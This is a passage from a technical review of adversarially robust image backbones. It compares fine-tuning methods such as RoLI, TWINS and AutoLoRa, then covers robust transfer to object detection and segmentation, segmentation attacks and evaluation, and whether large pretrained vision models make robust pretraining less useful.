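| All | 0.92% | 59.12% | 0.16% | 49.13% |
| Adapters | 4.26% | 55.70% | 3.90% | 52.73% |
| LoRA | 13.51% | 56.88% | 1.49% | 50.25% |
| Bias terms | 7.06% | 56.94% | 0.79% | 52.43% |
| Visual prompts | 14.62% | 57.38% | 11.50% | 53.07% |
| Final layer only | 21.91% | 37.30% | 47.10% | 54.47% |

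On Caltech-256, the linear probe reaches 86% of its final robustness without adversarial training, while full fine-tuning reaches almost none. The probe inherits the most because it leaves the backbone's features unchanged. Those frozen features suit CIFAR-10 less well, because its images are less like ImageNet's, and the adversarial probe falls far behind the other methods there. With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, LoRA also inherits more robustness than the probe, keeping 21.58% after standard fine-tuning compared with 19.87%.

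The subtraction understates what pretraining contributes to full fine-tuning. By this measure, pretraining accounts for only 0.16 points of the fully fine-tuned Swin-B's Caltech-256 robustness. Yet the same adversarial fine-tuning reaches only 34.77% from standard weights, 14 points lower than from robust weights. Adversarial fine-tuning can apparently preserve or rebuild robustness that standard fine-tuning would have destroyed.

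The probe's advantage on Caltech-256 may also depend on the architecture. Liu and colleagues trained an adversarial probe on a robust ResNet-50 and let the batch-normalisation statistics adapt to the new images. The probe reached 36.17% robust accuracy, compared with 48.37% for full adversarial fine-tuning. The changing statistics may have damaged the features, a problem Swin-B and ViT-B would avoid because they have no such statistics.

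Hua and colleagues predict when an adversarial probe will do well by comparing the clean accuracy of a standard probe with that of standard full fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, the Swin-B probe's clean accuracy is 3% lower in relative terms, and the adversarial probe is 11% more robust than full adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the probe's clean accuracy is 8% lower, and the adversarial probe is 37% less robust. Across 51 models, the correlation between the clean accuracy difference and the robustness difference is 0.896. This correlation is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent points, because the plotted points reuse the same models in many pairs and cover only five datasets.

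### Starting from a trained final layer

A new final layer normally begins with random weights, so its first gradients carry little useful information back to the backbone. RoLI, short for robust linear initialisation, trains that layer before touching anything else. With θ₀ for the robust backbone's weights and w for the final layer's, it runs two stages:

1. Freeze the backbone and solve
$$w_1=\arg\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta_0,w,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$
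2. Starting from θ₀ and w₁, minimise the same adversarial loss over all the weights, usually with a lower learning rate.

The second stage can instead train adapters, LoRA corrections or bias terms. New adapters and LoRA corrections start at zero, so the model initially makes the same predictions as the probe.

Hua and colleagues used seven-step PGD at 8/255 in both stages. RoLI raised average clean accuracy across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, CUB200 and Dogs from 76.28% with full fine-tuning to 84.01%, and average robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 40.04% to 46.25%. Without Dogs, the average gain falls from 7.7 to 3.2 points in clean accuracy and from 6.2 to 2.6 points in robust accuracy.

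On Dogs, the second stage adds only 0.12 points to the probe's robust accuracy under PGD and leaves its clean accuracy unchanged. The final model does better than plain fine-tuning because the method doesn't damage the backbone.

RoLI adds a round of adversarial training, which nearly doubles the total computation if both stages run for the same number of epochs. Training the initial layer on unmodified images instead takes less computation. On Caltech-256, this gave 52.85% robust accuracy after full adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 49.13% from a random layer and 55.42% from RoLI, so it achieved more than half of RoLI's gain. On CIFAR-10, it improved on the random layer by only 0.2 points.

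### Keeping the pretraining statistics

TWINS changes which means and standard deviations batch normalisation uses. Plain fine-tuning computes them from the current batch. TWINS trains two copies of the network that share their weights but normalise differently. The adaptive copy uses the current batch's statistics, and the frozen copy uses those stored during robust pretraining. One training step runs as follows:

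1. Attack a batch of downstream images using the adaptive copy.
2. Send half of the attacked images through the adaptive copy and the other half through the frozen one.
3. Add the two losses and update the shared weights:
$$L_{\text{TWINS}}=\sum_{i\in\text{first half}}L_a(x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i\in\text{second half}}L_f(x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

Here L_a and L_f are the losses of the adaptive and frozen copies. Only the adaptive copy makes predictions after training. Splitting the batch keeps the extra memory and time per step negligible.

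The frozen copy also changes the size of the updates. In the adaptive copy, halving all the weights w that feed a normalised signal halves both the signal and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The gradient, however, doubles:

$$\|\nabla_w L_a\|=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\|\nabla_u L_a\|,\qquad u=\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, can therefore enlarge the gradient without improving its direction. It also enlarges the gradient's random variation. The frozen copy divides by a fixed standard deviation, so shrinking its weights has no such effect. A larger gradient there reflects a steeper slope in the loss.

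Liu and colleagues measured much larger gradients with TWINS than with plain adversarial fine-tuning. Relative to its average size, the gradient varied less with TWINS on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, and about as much on CIFAR-10. They argue that larger updates help the model leave a poor starting point quickly, while steadier updates reduce overfitting late in training. On CIFAR-100, TWINS reduced the drop between peak and final robust accuracy from 2.86 points to 0.52.

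TWINS thus moves the weights away from the robust backbone faster than plain fine-tuning does, but it preserves pretraining information in the stored statistics. When Liu and colleagues replaced these statistics with means of zero and standard deviations of one, both clean and robust accuracy fell. That version still beat plain fine-tuning in either clean or robust accuracy on some datasets, which suggests that the stored statistics and the altered updates both help.

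### Separating clean and adversarial gradients

*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) starts from the TRADES loss, whose clean and adversarial terms normally update the same backbone. Xu and colleagues computed the gradients of the two terms for each training image and found that they had low cosine similarity, meaning that they pointed in very different directions. Because TWINS had both higher gradient similarity and higher robust accuracy than plain TRADES fine-tuning, they concluded that conflicting gradients limit robustness.

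This evidence is suggestive at best. With millions of weights, two unrelated gradients are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a small step along one barely changes the other loss. Only a clearly negative similarity means that reducing one loss increases the other. TWINS also differs from plain fine-tuning in ways other than gradient similarity.

AutoLoRa sends the two objectives through different weights. A low-rank branch learns a compact correction BA to the backbone's weights θ, and clean images pass through the corrected network. The attacked images x̃ pass through the backbone itself:

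$$L=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss. The bar over θ means that the clean loss updates only A, B and the final layer, which both paths share, and not the backbone. The last term trains the backbone to make the same predictions on attacked images as the branch makes on the clean versions, so the backbone can still learn from clean images indirectly.

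Despite its name, AutoLoRa trains the whole backbone, so it is not a parameter-efficient method. Its low-rank branch adds about 5% more weights during training. The finished model drops the branch, so predictions take no longer.

The weights on the loss terms follow the branch's clean accuracy A_c on the training set:

$$\lambda_1=1-A_c,\qquad \lambda_2=6A_c$$

When A_c is 20%, the clean loss has weight 0.8, the adversarial loss 0.2 and the matching term 1.2. At 90%, the weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4. Training therefore focuses first on making the branch's predictions reliable, and later on robustness.

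The learning rate starts at 0.01. At set epochs, the algorithm checks robust accuracy on 5% of the training images held out for validation, halves the rate if progress has stalled, and returns to the best weights so far. As printed, one of the two conditions for halving would also be met if robust accuracy rose at every epoch. This is probably a misprint, and a reimplementation should count the epochs in which accuracy improves.

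AutoLoRa mainly reduces hyperparameter tuning. Xu and colleagues report no training times. For TWINS, Liu and colleagues list five learning rates, four weight-decay settings and six values of λ. That makes 120 combinations if they ran them all, compared with 20 for plain fine-tuning. The automatic learning rate does not itself make the model more robust. Adding it to TWINS on a ResNet-18 lowered robust accuracy under PGD by 0.04 to 1.31 points on four datasets.

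### The gains under AutoAttack

The next table compares each method with its own baseline. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, or 4/255 where marked with an asterisk. All backbones were robustly pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255, and all methods used 8/255 in fine-tuning. The TWINS columns show averages over three runs.

| Downstream task | ResNet-50, ordinary adversarial loss | With TWINS | ResNet-50, TRADES loss | With AutoLoRa | Swin-B, ordinary adversarial loss | With RoLI |
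|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.81% / 47.56% | 91.56% / 48.99% | 86.33% / 51.67% | 86.93% / 52.00% | 93.02% / 54.9% | 94.18% / 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.02% / 24.93% | 70.95% / 26.06% | 63.25% / 28.26% | 66.20% / 29.50% | 74.36% / 31.8% | 76.25% / 32.7% |
| Caltech-256 | 75.31% / 43.39% | 76.92% / 42.43% | 66.78% / 42.17% | 69.85% / 42.63% | 77.35% / 62.6%* | 83.78% / 70.4%* |
| CUB200 | 65.51% / 23.25% | 67.89% / 21.89% | 57.27% / 23.09% | 62.78% / 24.40% | 70.83% / 49.7%* | 74.28% / 52.1%* |
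| Stanford Dogs | 59.50% / 11.90% | 65.25% / 13.95% | 62.68% / 12.73% | 62.33% / 17.44% | 65.85% / 20.1% | 91.55% / 30.9% |

Results are comparable only within each pair of columns. The Caltech-256 splits also differ. RoLI uses 14,649 training images and TWINS uses about 27,500.

RoLI has the largest gains, but mostly on Caltech-256 and Dogs, where a probe already does well. On the two CIFAR datasets it gains 1.4 and 0.9 points. The AutoAttack results are all multiples of 0.1%, which is consistent with a test on 1,000 images. If the test was that small, the CIFAR gains could be due to chance.

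TWINS raises clean accuracy on all five datasets. It raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Dogs but lowers it on Caltech-256 and CUB200. The average robust gain is 1.21 points in the TWINS paper's main results, which use the more robust of two runs for each method, but 0.46 points when results are averaged over three runs.

AutoLoRa improves robust accuracy on all five datasets by 0.3 to 4.7 points. On the DTD texture dataset, it also adds 2.2 points to plain TRADES fine-tuning. Its gains over TWINS are smaller, at 0.3 to 3.0 points across the six datasets. Xu and colleagues ran three random seeds and report p-values below 0.05 for all these AutoAttack comparisons, though three seeds give little information about how results vary. They also chose each model's best checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test images, which inflates the results of every method.

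RoLI's claimed record is weak evidence for the method itself, because Hua and colleagues compared their Swin-B results with TWINS and AutoLoRa results copied from the earlier papers, which used ResNet-50. Plain fine-tuning of Swin-B already beat both methods on average, with 76.28% clean accuracy and 40.04% robust accuracy under PGD.

### Better-tuned baselines

Tuning weight decay removes most of TWINS's robustness advantage over plain adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. In the main results, plain fine-tuning has 23.47% accuracy under AutoAttack and TWINS has 26.73%. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.01 brings plain fine-tuning to 27.16%. The best TWINS result over the same settings is 27.81%, so the lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.7. On CIFAR-10, when each method uses its most robust setting, TWINS still leads by 3.2 points in robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 2.4 points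 lower.

Stopping early has a similar effect. On CIFAR-100, TWINS leads by 2.56 points under PGD at the end of training, but by only 0.22 points when each method is compared at its peak. On CUB200, the lead at the peak is still 2.16 points, though it disappears under AutoAttack.

The choice of checkpoint matters as much as the method. Starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained at 8/255 instead of 4/255 raises the AutoAttack accuracy of plain adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 to 27.71%, again above the main TWINS result. TWINS on the same backbone adds 0.9 points of robust accuracy and 2.7 points of clean accuracy. Both checkpoints are free to download, so it makes sense to compare them before adopting a more complicated training method.

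AutoLoRa's comparison with its baselines is somewhat fairer because Xu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for every method. They also took the baselines' learning rates and weight decay from grid searches by Liu and colleagues. Those searches used ResNet-50, so the ResNet-18 baselines may be poorly tuned. Even the ResNet-50 baselines all used a weight decay of 0.0001, which gave plain fine-tuning its worst CIFAR-100 result in the TWINS experiments. That result came from training with a different loss, so it does not show how much of AutoLoRa's gain would remain against better-tuned baselines.

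RoLI's baseline looks better tuned. Its search covered several learning rates and weight-decay settings, with a separate validation set and early stopping. Hua and colleagues tuned RoLI over a wider range of learning rates, but the baseline's best rate for full fine-tuning lay inside the narrower range, so the narrower search probably did little harm. Giving the backbone a lower learning rate than the final layer might prevent some of the same damage without a separate first stage, but they did not try it.

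### Training a small share of the weights

Training fewer weights is another way to limit damage to the backbone. The next table gives Swin-B's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, averaged with and without Dogs, for both ways of initializing the final layer.

| Weights trained | Random start: five datasets | Random start: without Dogs | RoLI start: five datasets | RoLI start: without Dogs |
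|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.04% | 43.86% | 46.25% | 46.42% |
| Bias terms | 43.74% | 43.99% | 44.20% | 43.44% |
| LoRA | 42.17% | 42.90% | 44.37% | 43.77% |
| Adapters | 42.43% | 42.48% | 43.34% | 42.39% |
| Visual prompts | 43.12% | 43.13% | – | – |

With a random final layer, all four partial methods beat full fine-tuning on average, but nearly all of the advantage comes from Dogs. Without Dogs, training the bias terms matches full fine-tuning and the other methods are slightly worse. With the RoLI start, full fine-tuning has the highest average with or without Dogs. Visual prompts have no RoLI result because adding prompts changes the network's output even when they are zero, so training could not begin from the probe's predictions.

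Partial methods have a clearer advantage on ViT-B. When the final layer is initialized randomly, LoRA averages 50.72% robust accuracy over CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, compared with 44.15% for full fine-tuning. LoRA also leads by nearly 5 points on CIFAR-10 alone, so its advantage does not depend on Caltech-256, where the frozen probe excels.

RoLI does not always help partial fine-tuning. On CUB200, it lowers the robust accuracy of bias tuning from 29.88% to 25.70% under PGD, and from 46.2% to 43.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The adversarial probe is already less robust than bias tuning on this dataset, and changing only a few weights may not be enough to overcome a poor initialization.

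Partial methods can still overfit. On Dogs, adapters overfit when the final layer was initialized randomly, but not when it was initialized with RoLI. These methods also still require most of the computation, since the attacks involve the whole network. Their main savings are in training memory and in storage, since several tasks can share one backbone.

Newer methods choose which of the original weights to train. Wang and colleagues rank weights by the size of their gradients under attack and update only the top 5% in a transformer's main layers. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, this beats LoRA by 2.83 points under 20-step PGD at 8/255 and also beats full adversarial fine-tuning. The paper describes its backbones as pretrained on ImageNet but doesn't say they were robust. A robust backbone already resists some attacks, so different weights might have the largest gradients.

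### An order for trying them

1. Train an adversarial probe with the backbone in evaluation mode, and keep it as the model to beat.
2. Fine-tune all the weights from that probe at several lower learning rates. Stop when robust accuracy on validation images stops rising.
3. For a ResNet, compare pretraining budgets and weight-decay settings before trying TWINS. Transformers such as Swin-B normalise each image separately and store no statistics, so TWINS would need redesigning for them.
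4. Try AutoLoRa if there is too little computing time for a large search, using plain TRADES fine-tuning as its baseline.
5. If many tasks must share one backbone, compare bias tuning and LoRA from both a random layer and the probe.
6. Run AutoAttack on the finalists with several random seeds. Prefer the simpler method if its results overlap with those of the others.

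## Robust backbones in object detection and semantic segmentation

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. Both usually start from an ImageNet backbone, so a robust backbone can be swapped in without redesigning the rest of the model. There is limited evidence that a robust backbone improves scores on unmodified images, but it clearly helps when the whole model then goes through adversarial training.

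### How the backbone fits in

A classifier averages its backbone's last grid of features into one list of numbers. Detectors and segmentation models keep the grid because they have to locate things. Many also use grids from earlier layers. New layers added to the backbone turn these features into predictions.

In Faster R-CNN, some of the new layers propose regions that may contain an object, and others classify each region and adjust its box. Mask R-CNN also marks the pixels of each object, a task called instance segmentation. FCOS predicts boxes from positions on the grid without first proposing regions, while DN-DETR uses a transformer to predict the whole set of boxes. Segmentation models such as UPerNet and Segmenter use a decoder to produce class scores for every pixel.

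Benchmarks for both tasks measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the prediction and the true region divided by the total area they cover. A detection is correct if its class is right and its IoU reaches a threshold. Accepting less confident detections finds more objects (higher recall) but usually adds false detections (lower precision). Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over classes. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the main score for the COCO dataset averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

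Mean IoU (mIoU) scores segmentation by counting pixels over the whole test set. With K classes, and TP, FP and FN for the true positives, false positives and false negatives of class s,

$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}$$

Suppose sky fills 90% of the pixels and birds fill the rest. A model that labels every pixel as sky has 90% pixel accuracy but only 45% mIoU, because its IoU is 90% for sky and zero for birds.

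### Scores on unmodified images

Salman and colleagues trained detectors from standard and robust ResNet-50 backbones on PASCAL VOC (20 object classes) and COCO (80 classes). They also trained Mask R-CNN for instance segmentation on COCO. On all three tasks, the best robust backbone gave higher AP than the standard one.

The search over ε gave robust backbones more chances to score well. On VOC, Salman and colleagues compared one standard backbone with 12 robust ones. On COCO, they first ran a short training schedule from every ε, then ran a longer schedule for the standard backbone and the three robust backbones with the highest box AP. They averaged the long runs over four repeats to reduce noise.

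The standard baseline was also weak. Salman and colleagues used the ResNet-50 design from the torchvision library, but did not tune it or the robust versions for Detectron2, their detection software. Detectron2's default settings suit the slightly different ResNet-50 in the original code release, and torchvision versions are known to do worse with them. The best robust backbone still beats the original weights on VOC detection and COCO instance segmentation, but trails them by 0.07 points of box AP on COCO detection.

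Yamada and Otani found in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* that clean scores fall as ε grows. That result and these gains can both hold if a small ε helps and a large one hurts. For clean AP, it makes sense to try a backbone trained with a small ε and compare it with the best standard weights available for the chosen software.

### Blur, noise and weather

Yamada and Otani mainly tested robustness to common corruptions, not adversarial attacks. They compared a standard ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s pretrained on artificially altered images (ANT and DeepAug+AugMix), and Swin-T, a small Swin transformer with standard pretraining. The table shows what percentage of its clean score each model lost on corrupted images when the backbone stayed frozen. The score is AP on COCO and mIoU on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with 150 classes.

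| Backbone | COCO: noise | COCO: blur | COCO: digital | COCO: weather | ADE20K: noise | ADE20K: blur | ADE20K: digital | ADE20K: weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 44.0% | 21.2% | 17.6% | 49.0% | 29.4% | 17.0% | 25.7% |
| ANT | 21.9% | 39.3% | 17.7% | 16.2% | 17.8% | 23.4% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| DeepAug+AugMix | 16.4% | 29.3% | 15.5% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.1% |
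| Standard Swin-T | 18.0% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 23.5% | 16.4% | 14.3% |

With frozen backbones, the specially trained ResNets did best on blur and digital corruptions, and Swin-T did best on weather. After full fine-tuning, Swin-T lost the smallest share of its performance on both datasets. Yamada and Otani suggest that robustness from the architecture survives fine-tuning because only the weights change. This is plausible, but they compared only two architectures and trained Swin-T with its own settings, so the training recipe could explain some of the difference.

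Fine-tuning with the augmentation method PRIME, which adds altered images, raised mIoU on corrupted ADE20K images from 28.6% to 30.6% and barely changed clean mIoU. On COCO, it lowered AP from 36.4% to 31.5% on clean images and from 28.3% to 24.8% on corrupted ones.

ResNets adversarially pretrained with larger ε lost a smaller share of their performance to corruption in both object detection and semantic segmentation, but they started from lower clean scores, so a smaller percentage drop does not necessarily mean a higher score on corrupted images. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help corruption robustness transfer.

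### Why attacks on many outputs are harder

While an attack on a classifier only has to change one label, a segmentation attack has to change the labels of 100,000 or more pixels with one shared perturbation. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains why PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss does this badly.

PGD adds up the loss over all pixels and follows the gradient of the total. For one pixel with class scores u and probability p_y for the correct class, the size of the cross-entropy gradient satisfies

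$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2\;\le\;\|\nabla_u \mathrm{CE}\|_2^2\;\le\;(1-p_y)^2+(1-p_y)$$

The attack's gradient comes mostly from pixels that are already misclassified. A pixel that the attack has pushed down to p_y = 0.01, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class, has a gradient of at least 0.99, compared with at most about 0.1 for a correctly classified pixel with p_y = 0.99.

Croce and colleagues combine three attacks into the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), each with a different loss:

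- **Masked cross-entropy** ignores pixels that the model already misclassifies.
- **Balanced masked cross-entropy** also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. This targets mIoU, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence** measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches zero, so pixels that are confidently wrong lose influence without a mask.

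Each attack runs for 300 steps, starting with a budget of 2ε and reducing it to 1.5ε and then ε, which helps the attack avoid getting stuck. For pixel accuracy, SEA takes the most damaging of the three results for each image. For mIoU, the most damaging choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others, so SEA changes one image at a time to search for a combination with a low mIoU.

Detectors predict both classes and boxes, so an attacker can raise the classification loss, the box loss or both. Attacking the classes usually does more damage. On COCO, a robust Faster R-CNN scored 25.5% AP50 under a classification attack and 40.5% under a box attack.

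### How weak attacks misled earlier work

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, re-tested AARD, a detector whose original paper reported 41.5% AP50 on VOC under attacks on its classification loss. They used the released code and weights and kept the ℓ∞ budget ε at 8/255, but reduced the PGD step size from ε to ε/4. AP50 fell to 0.7%. AARD relies on a component that recognises attacked images, but it worked only on large perturbations, so an attack using several small steps evaded it.

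Segmentation has the same problem. The next table shows pixel accuracy under SEA and two earlier segmentation attacks, CosPGD and SegPGD, each run for 300 steps.

| Model | ℓ∞ budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, an earlier defence (VOC) | 2/255 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| UPerNet, two-step adversarial training from a standard backbone (ADE20K) | 1/255 | 18.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
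| UPerNet, five-step adversarial training from a robust backbone (VOC) | 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| The same model | 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% |

All three attacks give similar results for the robust model at its training budget of 4/255. Their results differ most for fragile models and for budgets near the point where a model breaks down, which are the cases where testers most need reliable results.

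Neither group's evaluation is fully equivalent to AutoAttack. SEA has no gradient-free attack, so it could miss gradient masking. Li and colleagues report results for their three 20-step PGD attacks separately, and using the worst of the three for each image could give a lower score.

### Object detectors from a robust backbone

Li and colleagues initialise a detector's backbone with the robust ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues released, then adversarially fine-tune all the detector's weights. They use the AdamW optimiser and train the backbone at a tenth of the other layers' learning rate. They keep computation close to that of ordinary detector training by using the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues.

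The table shows AP50 on COCO. Each cell gives the clean score, then the score under an attack that maximised the classification loss with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, standard backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2% / 0.1% | 41.2% / 18.6% | 49.3% / 25.5% |
| FCOS | 60.9% / 1.4% | 35.6% / 17.7% | 46.6% / 25.2% |
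| DN-DETR | 61.9% / 0.2% | 44.8% / 18.4% | 49.1% / 27.7% |

The robust backbone raises AP50 by 7 to 9 points under attack and by 4 to 11 points on clean images. Better clean detection accounts for some of the gain under attack. If the ratio of attacked to clean AP50 had stayed the same, Faster R-CNN would have gained 3.7 points under attack instead of 6.9, and DN-DETR 1.8 instead of 9.3. The standard-backbone runs follow the recipe of earlier papers, so differences in optimiser and learning rates may also contribute.

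How much the robust backbone helps DN-DETR depends on the attack. When the attack targets the boxes, DN-DETR's AP50 is 43.8% with the robust backbone and 43.6% with the standard one. Even with the robust backbone, all three detectors remain poor at finding small objects, with a COCO-style AP of only 5% to 6% on them under the classification attack.

The choice of backbone affects robustness more than the choice among these three detectors. With ResNet-50, the detectors' scores under attack are within 2.5 points of each other. Replacing it with a robust ConvNeXt-T of similar size adds 4 to 7 points to each. The pretraining recipe matters too. Li and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with two adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-T. With the version that had 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, the detector reached 29.8% AP50 under attack, and with the version that had 48.8%, it reached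 32.4%. Robust accuracy on ImageNet is a sensible first guide for choosing a backbone, although two checkpoints are not enough to establish a rule.

Perturbations made for one detector did more damage to detectors with the same backbone than to those with a different one. Sharing a public backbone is therefore a risk, because an attacker who knows which one a company uses can develop perturbations on another detector built from it.

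### Segmentation models from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues call their method PIR-AT, for pre-trained ImageNet robust models with adversarial training. They initialize the backbone from an ℓ∞-robust ImageNet classifier and the decoder with random weights, then train the whole model using PGD and the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Training with the losses that make SEA a strong attack brought no improvement.

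The next table gives mIoU under SEA for models trained with five attack steps. The two models in each row have the same architecture and number of training epochs.

| Dataset and model | Clean: standard start | Clean: robust start | 4/255: standard start | 4/255: robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | 73.1% | 75.2% | 59.0% | 64.9% |
| VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-S | 74.6% | 76.6% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
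| ADE20K, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | 26.1% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 17.2% |
| ADE20K, Segmenter with ViT-S | 26.8% | 28.7% | 11.1% | 14.9% |

Starting from a robust backbone improves both scores in every row. The robust UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T scores only 2 points below the ordinarily trained model's 77.2% clean mIoU on VOC, but more than 9 points below its 41.1% on ADE20K. The ADE20K scores look lower than published scores for the same architectures because they count background as a class, which many papers leave out.

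Croce and colleagues also varied the amount of training for UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T on VOC. The compute column shows the number of passes through the network relative to two-step training for 50 epochs, which is set to 1.

| Start | Attack steps | Epochs | Relative compute | Clean mIoU | mIoU at 4/255 | mIoU at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 50 | 1 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 1 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
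| Standard | 5 | 50 | 2 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 2 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Standard | 2 | 300 | 6 | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Standard | 5 | 300 | 12 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

The benefit is clearest when training uses the least computation. Two-step adversarial training for 50 epochs gives almost no robustness from a standard backbone, but 60.8% mIoU at 4/255 from a robust one. With five steps, a standard backbone needs six times as many epochs to match a robust one. The main advantage of a robust backbone on VOC is therefore that it greatly reduces the computation needed, provided a pretrained one is already available.

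When Li and colleagues adversarially trained detectors from a standard backbone for ten times the usual length, robustness still levelled off well below that of detectors trained from a robust backbone. The two groups used different architectures, optimisers and forms of adversarial training, so it is unclear why their results differ.

### What to freeze and what to train

A robust backbone can lose most of its benefit if its weights change too fast, even when every training image is adversarial. Li and colleagues varied the backbone's learning rate in Faster R-CNN on VOC, using AdamW and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

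| Backbone's learning rate, relative to the other layers | Clean AP50 | AP50 under the classification attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| 0.01 | 67.5% | 30.8% |
| 0.05 | 69.0% | 31.1% |
| 0.1 | 69.7% | 32.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.4% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 21.2% |

At the full learning rate, the robust backbone is barely better than a standard one that has already been through ordinary detector training, which reaches 54.2% clean and 20.0% attacked AP50 with the same optimiser. Freezing the backbone is much safer and lowers attacked AP50 by only 2.2 points compared with the best learning rate. The optimiser also matters, since SGD at the full learning rate still gives 64.7% clean and 29.0% attacked AP50.

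Croce and colleagues used the same learning rate for UPerNet's backbone and decoder and still benefited from starting with a robust backbone, so the backbone's rate doesn't always have to be a tenth of the rest of the model's. For a detector, a tenth is a good first value, and freezing the backbone is the fallback when there is no time to tune the rate.

An image classification experiment suggests why the backbone needs this protection. Li and colleagues split a ResNet-50 into early and late halves with about the same number of weights, then adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training the early half gave 38.56% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 9.88% for the late half. The later layers can do little to correct a perturbation that has grown in the early ones.

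The new layers should be trained on adversarial images even when the backbone stays frozen, because all the robust scores above come from models trained that way. Li and colleagues did not test a detector whose new layers were trained only on unmodified images, which would be the equivalent of a standard linear probe. Anyone who wants to avoid adversarial training would have to attack such a detector before trusting it, using small PGD steps against both the class and box losses.

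## Whether robust backbones still help beside large pretrained vision models

The 2020 studies that drew attention to robust backbones compared networks pretrained on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images. Engineers can now start from much larger models pretrained without adversarial training. OpenAI trained CLIP (2021) on 400 million captioned images. Meta trained DINOv2 (2023) on 142 million unlabeled images and released DINOv3 in 2025.

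### Clean accuracy against more data

A robust ResNet-50 and a standard CLIP model differ in architecture, data and training objective as well as in robustness. If CLIP gives higher clean accuracy on a new task, the comparison helps an engineer choose between the two models but doesn't show whether adversarial training helps. Separating the effect of adversarial training from that of the pretraining data requires four backbones with the same architecture: a standard and a robust one pretrained on ImageNet, and a standard and a robust one pretrained on a larger dataset. The 2020 studies include only the ImageNet pair.

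Results on Caltech-256 allow a rough comparison. After full fine-tuning, Salman and colleagues' best robust network had 87.92% clean accuracy, and their best standard network had 86.54%. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues reached about 90% with a standard ViT-Base pretrained on 14 million images. The ViT was therefore about 2 points more accurate than the robust network, which was 1.4 points more accurate than the standard one. The 2-point gap may not come only from the larger pretraining dataset, because the ViT also has a newer architecture and the two groups may have split Caltech-256 differently.

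There are two reasons to expect robust pretraining to add less to clean accuracy at larger scale. First, the gain shrinks when standard baselines are better, as the linear probes on CIFAR-10 showed. Second, robust backbones did relatively better on tasks far from ImageNet, and a dataset of several hundred million web pictures probably leaves fewer tasks that far from the pretraining data. Both arguments are guesses until someone tests matched robust and standard backbones on the same target tasks.

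### Does scale alone give robustness?

Standard pretraining on 14 million images gives little protection. On Caltech-256, the same ViT-Base ended with about 10% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 1/255.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares backbones with the same architecture, ResNet-18, pretrained by 11 methods on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Classifiers built on the ImageNet backbones had lower average accuracy under attack on all six downstream tasks, even though ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10. On STL10, a ten-class dataset of small photographs, the averages were 35.97% for ImageNet and 52.03% for CIFAR-10.

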